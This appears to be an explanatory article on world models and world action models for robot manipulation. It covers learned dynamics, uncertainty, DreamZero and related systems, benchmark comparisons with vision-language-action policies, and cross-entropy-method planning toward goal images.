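# World action models and learned dynamics in robot planning: how robots act on predicted futures, and what happens when the predictions are overconfident

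## World models, learned dynamics and planning

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. In robotics, the environment is whatever the robot can see and touch, and the actions are its own motor commands. A robot with such a model can compare the predicted results of several movements before making any of them. This is useful because real trials are slow and some break things. In their survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that robot arms work through contact, often with part of the scene hidden, and that some of the changes they make are irreversible.

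A robot arm carrying a full cup of water past an open laptop to a shelf can try again if it stops a few centimetres short, but no later movement can repair the damage if it spills water on the keyboard. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) study nearly the same scene in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*. A planner that checks only for collisions accepts a path directly above the laptop because the path touches nothing, even though a spill could ruin the machine. The hazard also depends on what the arm is holding. In the experiments of *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a safety filter (a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a failure) let the arm turn a dry sponge and carry it over electronic devices without extra caution, but restricted the arm much more when it held a cup of water.

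### States, actions and costs

The *state* describes everything in the scene that affects what happens next. For the cup task, that means the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position and tilt of the cup, the motion of the water in it and the position of the laptop. The robot receives *observations*, which are camera images and readings from sensors in the joints, but has no direct access to the state. An *action* is a command to the motors for one time step, for example to move the gripper a short distance.

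A *policy* is a rule that maps observations to actions. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write it as a probability distribution:

$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $l$ is an optional instruction in words ("put the cup on the shelf") and the output is a chunk of the next $k$ actions.

A *cost* is a number that measures how undesirable a state or an action is, and a planner looks for the actions with the lowest total. Much of the literature works with *reward* instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. A lot depends on what goes into the cost. Distance to the shelf is the obvious choice for the cup, but if that is the only term, a plan that drenches the laptop on the way scores as well as a dry one. Lee and colleagues therefore add a term for risk. Their planner looks for the arm trajectory $\mathbf{q}$ that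 minimises

$$J_{\text{motion}}(\mathbf{q}) + \lambda \int V \, ds$$

where $J_{\text{motion}}$ collects ordinary motion-planning costs, $V$ is the risk at each point along the path and $\lambda$ sets how much the risk counts. For a cup of water $V$ is high above the laptop. It falls with distance, and it falls further where a solid object such as a shelf stands between the two. Collisions stay forbidden outright, whereas the risk is only a price, and a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh it. $V$ also depends on where the cup is and takes no account of how fast the arm swings it or how far it tilts. To find out whether a particular movement will spill, the robot needs a prediction of what the water will do.

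### From one state to the next

The rule that takes a state and an action to the next state is the *dynamics*, or transition function:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

For a rigid arm, engineers can derive much of $f$ from mechanics, but this is harder for water, cloth and slipping contacts. Wang and colleagues observe that a physics-based model needs assumptions about contact, friction and materials that are hard to identify from vision alone. The alternative is *learned dynamics*, a mapping from state and action to next state that engineers fit to data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes this task as ordinary curve fitting. The robot records many transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A training algorithm then adjusts a neural network until its predictions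 are close to the recorded next states.

A single prediction covers one time step, often a fraction of a second. To look further ahead, the planner feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, and repeats. The sequence of predicted states is a *rollout*, and the number of steps is the *horizon*. At ten steps per second, a horizon of 20 covers two seconds, which may be long enough to lift the cup but not to move it past the laptop. Each prediction after the first starts from the previous one, so any error in one carries into the next.

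Hou and colleagues give a general formula for a world model over a horizon $H$:

$$p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t, a_{t:t+H-1}, l)$$

The symbol $x$ stands for whatever the model predicts, whether physical states, compressed vectors or video frames. Unlike a policy, which outputs actions, a world model takes them as input. A planner can therefore use it to predict the results of movements the robot has not made, including some it perhaps should never make.

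Researchers do not quite agree on what counts as a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *World Models*, that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the term often means just a learned transition function and a reward predictor. Hou and colleagues use the term more broadly in one respect, since they count an instruction in words as a high-level action. But they also require the predicted future to change in the right way when the robot's action changes, so a video generator that only produces plausible-looking futures does not qualify. Wang and colleagues draw a similar line, and also exclude inverse-dynamics models, which infer the action that leads from one state to the next, and reward models, which score outcomes without predicting them.

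### Cameras and latent states

A camera image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, most of which record background details such as the table and the lighting. Robots that use cameras therefore usually pass the image through an *encoder*, a network that compresses it into a much shorter vector called the *latent state*. The dynamics model then predicts the next latent state, so a planner can run many rollouts without generating images.

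One image is often not enough. A photograph of the cup shows its tilt but gives no clue whether the water is swinging towards the rim or away from it. Zidan and colleagues express this by letting the encoder work on the whole history of observations and past actions,

$$s_t \sim q_\theta(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t})$$

so that the latent state carries information that no single frame contains.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured how much a predictive model's memory helped a controller drive in a simulated car race. They trained an encoder to compress images from 10,000 episodes of random driving into latent vectors, then trained a recurrent network (a network with an internal memory) to predict the next vector. A small controller that received only the current vector averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled through the sharper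 corners. Adding the recurrent network's memory to its input raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. Part of that gain may have come from the larger input, since a bigger controller without the memory reached 788.

Compression discards information, and the encoder's training determines what is lost. In a second game, the model of Ha and Schmidhuber did not keep the number of monsters right, yet their controller still learned to play. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a world model need not reconstruct every detail, provided it predicts the aspects that the planner or policy uses. However, it is hard to check what a latent vector has lost. The water line in a cup takes up very few pixels, so an encoder trained to reconstruct its images is barely penalized for leaving it out. If a full cup and a half-full one end up with the same vector, no dynamics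 model that works on those vectors can predict which of them will spill.

### Randomness and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the world or in the measurements, such as sensor noise or small irregularities in the motors. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Chua and colleagues distinguish them by the effect of more data: with unlimited data, epistemic uncertainty should vanish, while the noise would remain. For example, a model trained on an arm carrying half-full cups a thousand times may accurately estimate how much the outcome varies between trials, but have no basis for predicting what happens with cups filled to the brim.

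An input is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the data the model was trained on. A dynamics model takes a state and an action as input, so the input can be out of distribution even when the state is familiar. For example, the cup and its position may be familiar, but the arm jerks the cup faster than it ever did in training.

Many dynamics models represent uncertainty by predicting a mean and a variance for the next state. They are trained to assign high probability to the state that actually followed, and the variance captures the noise in the recorded data. Chua and colleagues point out that the variance takes arbitrary values for out-of-distribution inputs, which can disrupt planning, and they consider this problem under-appreciated. A small variance therefore does not prove that the model was trained on similar inputs.

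Their remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random resamples of the data. They found five networks sufficient in all their experiments. The networks should make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones far from the data, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same principle and describes rollouts that stay where this uncertainty is below a threshold. Disagreement is a good reason for caution, but agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because networks of the same design that learned from the same recordings can share a mistake.

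### History

*Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes a network that learned to predict the next sensory inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and was used to train a second network that chose the actions. Schmidhuber listed as a drawback that the model "may be wrong", and in one of his pole-balancing tests he got the best results by replacing the learned model with hand-written equations. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), Thrun, Möller and Linden chained copies of a learned model, feeding each prediction into the next copy, and improved a plan by following gradients back through the chain. Their tests included a robotics task. Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart (1992) developed the related idea of a "forward model", a network that first learns what the controls do and then helps to train the controller.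 PILCO (2011) used a probabilistic model to learn control from few real trials and took the model's own uncertainty into account. Ha and Schmidhuber popularized the term "world model" for deep networks in 2018. PlaNet planned with latent dynamics learned from pixels, and Dreamer trained policies on imagined trajectories. They extended the approach to camera images and a wider range of tasks.

### Three uses of a world model

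The most direct use of a learned model is to search for actions while the robot is running. The planner proposes many action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, adds up the predicted costs and picks the one with the lowest total. In PETS, a method by Chua and colleagues, the robot carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence and then plans again from what it observes. On the simulated half-cheetah running task, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard methods that learn without a model. Another advantage is that the dynamics do not depend on the goal, so if someone puts a laptop on the table, an engineer can add a term to the cost and keep the model, provided that its predictions still hold in the changed scene. However, this search takes computing time at every step.

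The model can also serve as a training environment. The policy learns from imagined rollouts, as in Dreamer, and then picks its actions directly, with no search at run time. *World-Gymnast* (2026) is a recent example with robots. This approach is attractive for an arm that carries water over electronics, since imagined spills damage nothing. But what the policy learns may not transfer to the real environment, and the second experiment of Ha and Schmidhuber is still the clearest example of that risk. Their agent trained entirely inside a learned model of a version of the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. A temperature setting controlled how random the model's predictions were.

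| Temperature during training | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent almost never died in the model but did no better in the real game than a random policy, which averaged 210. In early runs, it had found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever firing. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails in reality because it visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Raising the temperature made the model more random and such exploits harder, up to a point. The scores inside the model did not indicate which temperature was best, so the policies had to be tested in the real game. The agent's high scores in the model are a simple case of overconfidence,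 in which the predicted outcome is better than the real results justify.

The newest use of learned dynamics makes prediction part of the policy. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, map images and an instruction directly to actions without predicting the future scene, and Hou and colleagues argue that such reactive policies struggle with long tasks and accumulating errors. Some newer systems first predict how the scene should look and then infer the actions needed to produce it. Others, called world action models, generate future observations and actions together. It is not always clear how much prediction contributes at run time. Wang and colleagues caution that some recent systems benefit mostly from learning to predict during training, and comparatively little from generating predictions while the robot acts.

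A wrong prediction causes harm at a different point in each case. When a planner searches at run time, the error affects the arm's next movement, and a new observation may still correct it if the water hasn't spilled. A policy trained on predicted futures has already learned the error before it handles a real cup. When one network produces both the future and the action, the predicted video can show a dry laptop while the motor commands tip the cup.

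## What a world action model is

A world action model, or WAM, is a robot policy that models future observations and the robot's actions together. Given the latest camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", it generates a short predicted video, often in compressed form, and the motor commands that go with it. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the name in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* for their system, DreamZero, and for a group of earlier models that also predict the future to choose actions. They prefer this name to "video action model" because later systems may predict touch or force instead of images.

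A WAM represents the joint distribution

$$p(o_{t+1:t+H},\, a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_{\le t},\, q_t,\, l)$$

The model generates the two terms on the left of the bar, which are the camera images over the next $H$ time steps ($o_{t+1:t+H}$) and the sequence of motor commands over the same period ($a_{t:t+H-1}$). Its inputs, on the right, are the camera images up to now ($o_{\le t}$), the robot's state ($q_t$, as measured by sensors in the joints), and the instruction ($l$). *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) similarly describes DreamZero as a map from the interaction history and the instruction to a probability distribution over pairs of video and actions.

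A world action model should assign high probability to a pair of video and actions when the video plausibly continues the scene and shows the robot carrying out the instruction, and the actions would produce that video. A trained network only approximates this, so the video and the actions can disagree.

### Related models

Several simpler models can be derived from this distribution. Averaging over all possible videos gives a VLA, and averaging over all possible actions gives a video generator. Fixing the actions gives a simulator, and fixing the video gives an inverse-dynamics model.

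| Model | Distribution | What it provides for the cup of water |
|---|---|---|
| VLA | $p(a \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l)$ | Commands that move the cup to the shelf |
| Video generator | $p(o_{\text{future}} \mid o_{\le t}, l)$ | A clip of the cup moving to the shelf |
| Action-conditioned simulator | $p(o_{\text{future}} \mid o_{\le t}, a)$ | A clip of what happens if the arm makes a given movement |
| Inverse-dynamics model | $p(a \mid o_{\le t}, o_{\text{future}})$ | The commands that would produce a given clip |
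| WAM | $p(o_{\text{future}}, a \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l)$ | A clip and the commands that go with it |

A planner that uses a simulator has to search for a good movement, whereas a WAM generates one itself, which Ye and colleagues count as a main advantage. But each sample contains only one future for one movement, so it doesn't show what would have happened on a slower or flatter path. A WAM can predict that only if its designers also trained the network to predict the results of actions it receives as input.

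Researchers define the term differently. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines a WAM as a policy that couples action generation with observation prediction during inference, meaning while the robot is running. It also includes policies that learn to predict video in training and then drop the prediction branch, which fits that definition poorly. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a model only if it generates actions with a pretrained world model and leaves the architecture mostly unchanged. It therefore excludes MOTUS, a hybrid in which a separate vision-language model generates the actions. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists MOTUS as a WAM. Whether MOTUS counts as one affects the results, since it came second in one of the main comparisons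 between WAMs and VLAs.

The line between a video generator and a simulator also depends on the definition. The glossary in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, like Hou and colleagues, counts an instruction in words as an action, so by its definition a model that turns "put the cup on the shelf" into a video is a world model.

### How engineers build them

Most WAMs start from a video diffusion model, a network that generates video by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Engineers can train such a network on ordinary internet video, which contains far more moving objects than any collection of robot recordings. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang distinguish four ways of getting from this network to motor commands.

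The most literal approach goes back to UniPi, which Du, Yang and colleagues presented in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023). It uses two models in turn:

$$\hat{o} \sim p_{\text{video}}(\cdot \mid o_t, l), \qquad a \sim p_{\text{inverse}}(\cdot \mid o_t, \hat{o})$$

A video model generates a clip $\hat{o}$ of the task, and an inverse-dynamics model infers the actions that would produce it. The two can learn from different data, because only the inverse-dynamics model needs recordings with motor commands. Engineers can also add a step between them, such as estimating the cup's path from the clip and deriving the arm's movement from that path. However, the actions depend on the quality of the clip. If the clip shows the cup passing through the edge of the shelf, the inverse-dynamics model will still output commands.

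LingBot-VA, a model with 5.3 billion parameters, follows this order within one system. It alternates between predicting the next visual state and predicting the actions that lead to it, and each prediction can use the earlier ones in the sequence.

Cosmos Policy generates the future and the actions at the same time. Its developers started from Cosmos-Predict2, an NVIDIA video model with 2 billion parameters, and made few changes to it. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, Cosmos Policy encodes the robot's state, the future image and an estimate of how well the task will go as additional frames in the video model's latent space. The model is trained on all of these along with the actions, so it can control the robot directly or help a planner choose among candidate futures. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang see the shared representation as an advantage because the model learns actions together with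 the future they should bring about. But joint training needs robot data with recorded actions, which are much scarcer than ordinary video, and changes that improve the video don't always improve the actions.

Generating a finished video takes many denoising steps. Video Prediction Policy and GE-Act save time by passing intermediate features from a video model to a smaller network that generates the actions. GE-Act needs one denoising step for the visual part and ten for the actions. However, a person can't interpret these features as easily as a predicted video. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang warn that the design may not show whether such a policy is using real information about the future or just features that happen to correlate with the task.

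Prediction can also serve only as a training signal. The policy learns to predict future observations alongside its actions, and engineers remove the prediction branch before deployment, as in Fast-WAM. The policy then runs faster, but it no longer produces a predicted future that a person or a safety filter could check.

### From camera to motor in DreamZero

DreamZero generates video and actions at once, as Cosmos Policy does, but Ye and colleagues explain the design in terms of UniPi's two stages. In the notation used above, they split the joint distribution like this:

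$$p(o_{t+1:t+H}, a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l) = \underbrace{p(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l)}_{\text{video prediction}} \; \underbrace{p(a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_{\le t+H}, q_t)}_{\text{inverse dynamics}}$$

This is the ordinary rule for joint probabilities, plus the assumption that the actions depend on the instruction $l$ only through the video, which is why $l$ is missing from the second factor. Ye and colleagues trained a single network for both factors, rather than a separate one for each, because they expected the video and the actions to match better that way.

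Their main test robot was the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms. If someone asked it to put the cup on the shelf, the path from image to movement would be as follows:

1. The system joins the images from all the robot's cameras into one frame, and an encoder compresses the frame into latent vectors. Two other encoders process the instruction and the joint readings.
2. The network combines these inputs with its memory of earlier frames, which reaches back 6.6 seconds at most.
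3. Starting from random noise, it generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and the next 48 actions. It removes the noise from both in the same few steps.
4. A decoder turns the action part into target positions for the joints, relative to their current positions, and a filter smooths them.
5. The motors carry out the commands at 30 per second while the network works on the next chunk. When new camera images arrive, they replace the predicted frames in the memory, and the system discards the predicted video.

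The third step uses a method called flow matching. During training, the system mixes each recorded video latent $z_1$ and action chunk $a_1$ with random noise $z_0$ and $a_0$:

$$z_\tau = \tau z_1 + (1-\tau) z_0, \qquad a_\tau = \tau a_1 + (1-\tau) a_0$$

The mixture is pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and pure data at $\tau = 1$. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from noise to data, $v = [z_1, a_1] - [z_0, a_0]$, by minimising the squared error. To control the robot, it starts from noise at $\tau = 0$ and follows its predicted direction until it reaches $\tau = 1$. In the standard version of DreamZero, video and actions share $\tau$, so they finish together.

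Replacing predicted frames with real ones prevents errors in the video from building up from one chunk to the next, but it can't undo a wrong movement the arm has already made.

Speed was the main engineering problem. A simple implementation took about 5.7 seconds per chunk on a single GPU, so the robot would run out of commands long before the next chunk was ready. Ye and colleagues reduced this to about 150 milliseconds, or about seven chunks per second, on two GB200s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Part of the gain came from a variant called DreamZero-Flash. In training, its video is usually much noisier than its actions, so it learns to produce clean actions while the video is still rough. When the robot cleared a table, the standard model completed 83% of the task with four denoising steps and 52% with one. Flash completed 74% with one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that VLAs still need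 less compute, making over 20 predictions per second on consumer hardware.

DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and started from Wan2.1, a model that turns an image into a video. For the AgiBot, Ye and colleagues trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of people controlling the robot remotely in 22 environments, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. The average episode lasted 4.4 minutes and contained around 42 subtasks. These recordings were far more varied than the repeated demonstrations that developers usually collect.

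### DreamZero against VLAs

The case for world action models is that a video model has already learned how things move, so robot data are needed only to connect movement to motor commands. Vision-language-action models usually start from models trained on still images and text. Ye and colleagues argue that this training helps a robot identify the right object but teaches it little about unfamiliar motions, such as untying a shoelace.

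They tested this on real robots, always with objects and rooms absent from the training data. The two VLAs were GR00T N1.6, also from NVIDIA, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Both had already trained on thousands of hours of data from various robots before training on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. On ten kinds of task that appeared in those recordings, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the task on average, and the better VLA completed 27.4%. On ten new kinds, including ironing and removing a hat from a mannequin, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the better VLA 16.3%. Each average comes from 80 trials.

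These are large differences, but the scores give credit for partial progress. On new tasks with a single-arm Franka robot, DreamZero scored 49% for progress but completed only 22.5% of trials. GR00T completed 12.5% and π0.5 completed 7.5%. DreamZero's lead also shrank when Ye and colleagues trained each model further on a specific job. It was clearly better at packing fruit, but about equal to the best VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables. NVIDIA developed DreamZero and ran these tests itself, on the kind of varied data it expected to favour a WAM.

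Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the robot generally followed faithfully. A smaller version with 5 billion parameters was more prone to visual hallucinations, and it scored 21% on simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the full model after the same reduced training. Ye and colleagues therefore conclude that a better video model should make the robot perform better. Because the robot follows the video, it can also act directly on a prediction that looks convincing but is impossible.

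### Robustness to changed conditions

Zhang, Li and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, compared WAMs with VLAs from several developers on two simulated benchmarks. Both benchmarks vary seven things: camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. The first, LIBERO-Plus, uses a single arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the paper that introduced it, found that most VLAs were brittle despite nearly perfect scores on the original LIBERO tasks, and that almost all of them ignored the instruction. The second, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, is a two-armed benchmark that the Huawei group built to the same design.

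The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the models and changes. The last column covers all seven changes.

| Benchmark and model | Type | Original | Camera | Robot pose | Light | Noise | Layout | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus: LingBot-VA | WAM | 92.1 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 74.2 |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus: MOTUS | Hybrid | 87.0 | 21.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 43.1 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
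| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus: π0.5 | VLA | 78.4 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus: X-VLA | VLA | 65.6 | 23.2 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 49.7 | 34.8 | 53.1 |
| LIBERO-Plus: π0.5 | VLA | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus: Cosmos Policy | WAM | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus: GE-Act | WAM | 94.4 | 60.7 | 77.0 | 95.8 | 90.9 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
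| LIBERO-Plus: X-VLA | VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 71.4 |

A WAM won on one benchmark and a VLA on the other. LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 15.6 points on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, but it was already 13.7 points ahead before anything in the scene changed. The WAMs coped well with changes in lighting, noise and clutter, but much worse with changes in geometry. LingBot-VA fell from 92.1% to 28.9% when the camera moved. For the cup, this suggests that a WAM might tolerate a dim kitchen but fail if someone nudged the camera.

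Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute π0.5's strong result to its large and varied training data. They think a VLA can match a WAM's robustness if it trains on enough such data, while a WAM gets much of the benefit from its video model and needs less robot training. This seems fair, though implementation details also make a big difference on these benchmarks. The published LIBERO-Plus score for π0, an older VLA, is 53.6%, but the Huawei group got 69.4% with another implementation. That difference is more than four times the gap between π0.5 and Cosmos Policy.

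The comparison does not include DreamZero. Its released version doesn't work on these benchmarks without retraining, which would have been too expensive, and it takes more than 15 minutes to warm up.

The WAMs were also slower. On the same device, π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, while GE-Act took 300 and Cosmos Policy took 390. LingBot-VA took 480 milliseconds with its settings for real robots, but 5.2 seconds with its settings for RoboTwin, which use many more denoising steps. It therefore achieved its high RoboTwin score with settings that would be too slow for most real work. Newer designs have narrowed the gap. *ResWAM* (2026) reports 92 milliseconds, although possibly on different hardware.

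Later results on LIBERO-Plus are mostly close together. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, which is 2.1 points above π0.5, but its model still has trouble with changes of viewpoint. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports a lower score, 78.3%. In a press release, ACE Robotics (2026) claims 89.0% for its world model, Kairos, and gives 88.0% for the best VLA. A lead of one or two points in a simulator is weak evidence that either type of model is better, and the difference in training data is more interesting. On the standard RoboTwin benchmark, *Flex-π* (2026) reports 94.6% for a WAM and 93.9% for the strongest VLA, which had 76 times as much pretraining data. Without that data, the same VLA scored 10.3 points below the WAM on LIBERO-Plus.

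### How much the prediction contributes

Comparing finished systems can't show whether prediction causes a difference in performance, because the systems also differ in size, training data and other ways. Tang and colleagues, a group led from Samsung, therefore changed one design choice at a time within a fixed framework. They compared six ways of connecting video and actions, eight kinds of latent representation and four training objectives. They tested familiar conditions on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot, and changed conditions on LIBERO-Plus.

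In familiar conditions, a model trained only to imitate recorded actions, like a standard VLA, did better than every version with an added form of prediction. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes those conditions, adding video prediction to the training raised its success rate from 77.96% to 81.22%. Most of the gain came from tests with a changed camera viewpoint, where success rose by 13.32 points. There was no gain when the robot's starting pose or the layout changed. Training on all the objectives at once reduced the benefit, apparently because they interfered with each other. The best result, 83.15%, came from adding the other objectives only in the last fifth of training.

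Letting the actions draw on the generated future had a bigger effect. In two matched pairs of models, it raised scores on LIBERO-Plus by 16.14 and 14.93 points and lowered them on RoboCasa-GR1 by 2.33 and 4.00 points. Tang and colleagues then altered the generated future while the policy was running. Mixing it with noise changed the actions by less than 1% and hardly affected success, but reversing the order of its two parts lowered success on LIBERO-Plus by 24 to 32 points. So these policies did use the predicted future, but mainly for the order of events and much less for its detail. A sharp, realistic prediction is therefore weak evidence that the policy uses what the picture shows. This matters for the cup, because whether it spills depends on details such as the water line.

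This study's familiar and changed conditions come from different benchmarks with different robots, so some of the contrast may have nothing to do with familiarity. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested four ways of adding world modelling, and all of them beat a baseline that predicted only actions, both on the original LIBERO tasks and on LIBERO-Plus. The gains on RoboTwin 2.0 were greatest for long tasks. Both studies found that prediction helps when conditions change, but they differ on whether it reduces performance in familiar conditions.

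Tang and colleagues also checked their findings against DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots. Adding video prediction reduced the mean squared error of the predicted actions from 0.0769 to 0.0697. This test compared predictions with recorded actions without running the policy on a robot, so it can't show how often the policy would have completed a task.

### Real robots and vendors' claims

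Tests on physical robots are expensive, and most are small. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, criticises the usual practice of running 25 or fewer trials per condition, almost always without confidence intervals, and argues that such tests can't reliably distinguish models that perform similarly. By this standard, even DreamZero's results provide limited evidence about any single task, with eight trials per task on the AgiBot and two on the Franka.

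PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, is an attempt at a better comparison. In its test, a Franka arm picks items one at a time out of one bin and places them in another. Every model works with the same arm, gripper and objects, the evaluation is blind, and each model gets hundreds of runs. The organisers want to measure throughput and reliability over a long series of runs, since these matter to a warehouse. The method is sound for comparing WAMs with VLAs on a real robot, but the four models in the launch announcement were all VLAs, so that round provides no evidence about which would perform better.

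Much of the enthusiasm for WAMs comes from companies that sell or release them. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* promotes them as better than VLAs at adapting to unseen environments and new robots, and offers Cosmos 3 as a base for building them. NVIDIA says it trained Cosmos 3 on 767 million images, 348 million videos of real-world motion and 8 million action samples. Runway's *Praxis-1*, which builds on the company's video models, is an open-weight WAM, meaning that anyone can download the trained network. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) is another, with 7 billion parameters. When the company released it in September 2026, it claimed the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, a simulation benchmark run by NVIDIA, and up to 3.95 times the speed of the previous best open model.

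Other models have since overtaken it. In a later version of the leaderboard, which NVIDIA both runs and competes on, Praxis-1 ranks fifth, FLUX 3 Action sixth and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy eleventh. Praxis-1 succeeded in 555 of 1,200 trials, FLUX 3 Action in 515 and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy in 441, so all three failed more than half the time.

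## Planning by searching through predicted futures

The planners in this section have to search for a movement, unlike a WAM. They try thousands of action sequences in a world model and send the best one to the motors. The search adjusts the actions but leaves the model frozen, with the same parameters it had after training.

### Scoring a plan against a goal image

Most of these planners take a photograph of the desired result in place of an instruction in words, for example a picture of the cup standing on the shelf. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, set out the calculation in a form that several later systems share. An encoder $E$ turns the current image $o_0$ and the goal image $o_g$ into latent states. The learned dynamics $f$ then roll a candidate sequence of actions forward:

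$$\hat z_0 = E(o_0), \qquad z_g = E(o_g), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

The cost of the plan is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal:

$$C(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

A low cost means the model predicts a final scene whose latent state is close to that of the goal photograph. Like a cost based only on the distance to the shelf, it leaves out everything that happens on the way, including a spill.

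### The cross-entropy method

It is impossible to try every action sequence, so the planner needs a way to decide which ones to test. The usual choice is the cross-entropy method, or CEM, which samples plans at random and then samples again around the best of them. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced a small world model that uses the same planner as DINO-WM. With the released settings of both systems, one search runs like this:

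1. The planner starts with a normal distribution over plans, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in a plan. A plan has five blocks of five actions, and the model predicts one latent state per block.
2. It draws 300 plans from this distribution.
3. It rolls out each plan in the world model and computes the cost.
4. It keeps the 30 plans with the lowest cost, called the elites.
5. It sets the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites.
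6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 up to 30 times and returns the final mean as the plan.

Maes and colleagues used all 30 iterations for Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and 10 for their other tasks.

One iteration is small enough to work by hand if the numbers are smaller. Suppose the shelf is 20 cm to the right of the cup and a plan has just two movements. The latent state contains two numbers, the cup's position $x$ in centimetres and its tilt $\theta$ in degrees. The model predicts that the two movements add up, and that the cup ends with half a degree of tilt for every centimetre of the second movement. The goal is $x = 20$ and $\theta = 0$, and the cost counts 10 cm and 10 degrees as equally bad:

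$$C = \left(\frac{x - 20}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\theta}{10}\right)^2$$

The planner draws six plans with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Negative numbers are movements or tilts to the left.

| Plan | First movement (cm) | Second movement (cm) | Predicted position (cm) | Predicted tilt (degrees) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | −4 | 14 | −2 | 0.40 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 22 | 4 | 0.20 |
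| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 0.73 |
| D | −5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 |
| E | 2 | −12 | −10 | −6 | 9.36 |
| F | −10 | −4 | −14 | −2 | 11.60 |

If the planner keeps the best two, A and B, the new mean is a first movement of 16 cm and a second of 2 cm. The standard deviations shrink to 2 cm and 6 cm. The model predicts that the mean plan ends at 18 cm with a tilt of 1 degree, at a cost of 0.05, a quarter of the best sample's cost. The planner would sample the next six plans around this one.

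Further iterations would approach a first movement of 20 cm and no second movement, which has a cost of zero. That single jerk is about the worst way to move a full cup, but the toy model doesn't include the water, and the cost depends only on the final state.

CEM doesn't use the model's gradients, and because it only ranks the plans, doubling every predicted cost would leave the elites unchanged. But Maes and colleagues note that it may not find the best plan overall, and that it becomes harder to use when each action has many dimensions. Also, if some elites pass to the left of the laptop and others to the right, their mean may go straight over it, although later iterations will usually settle on one side.

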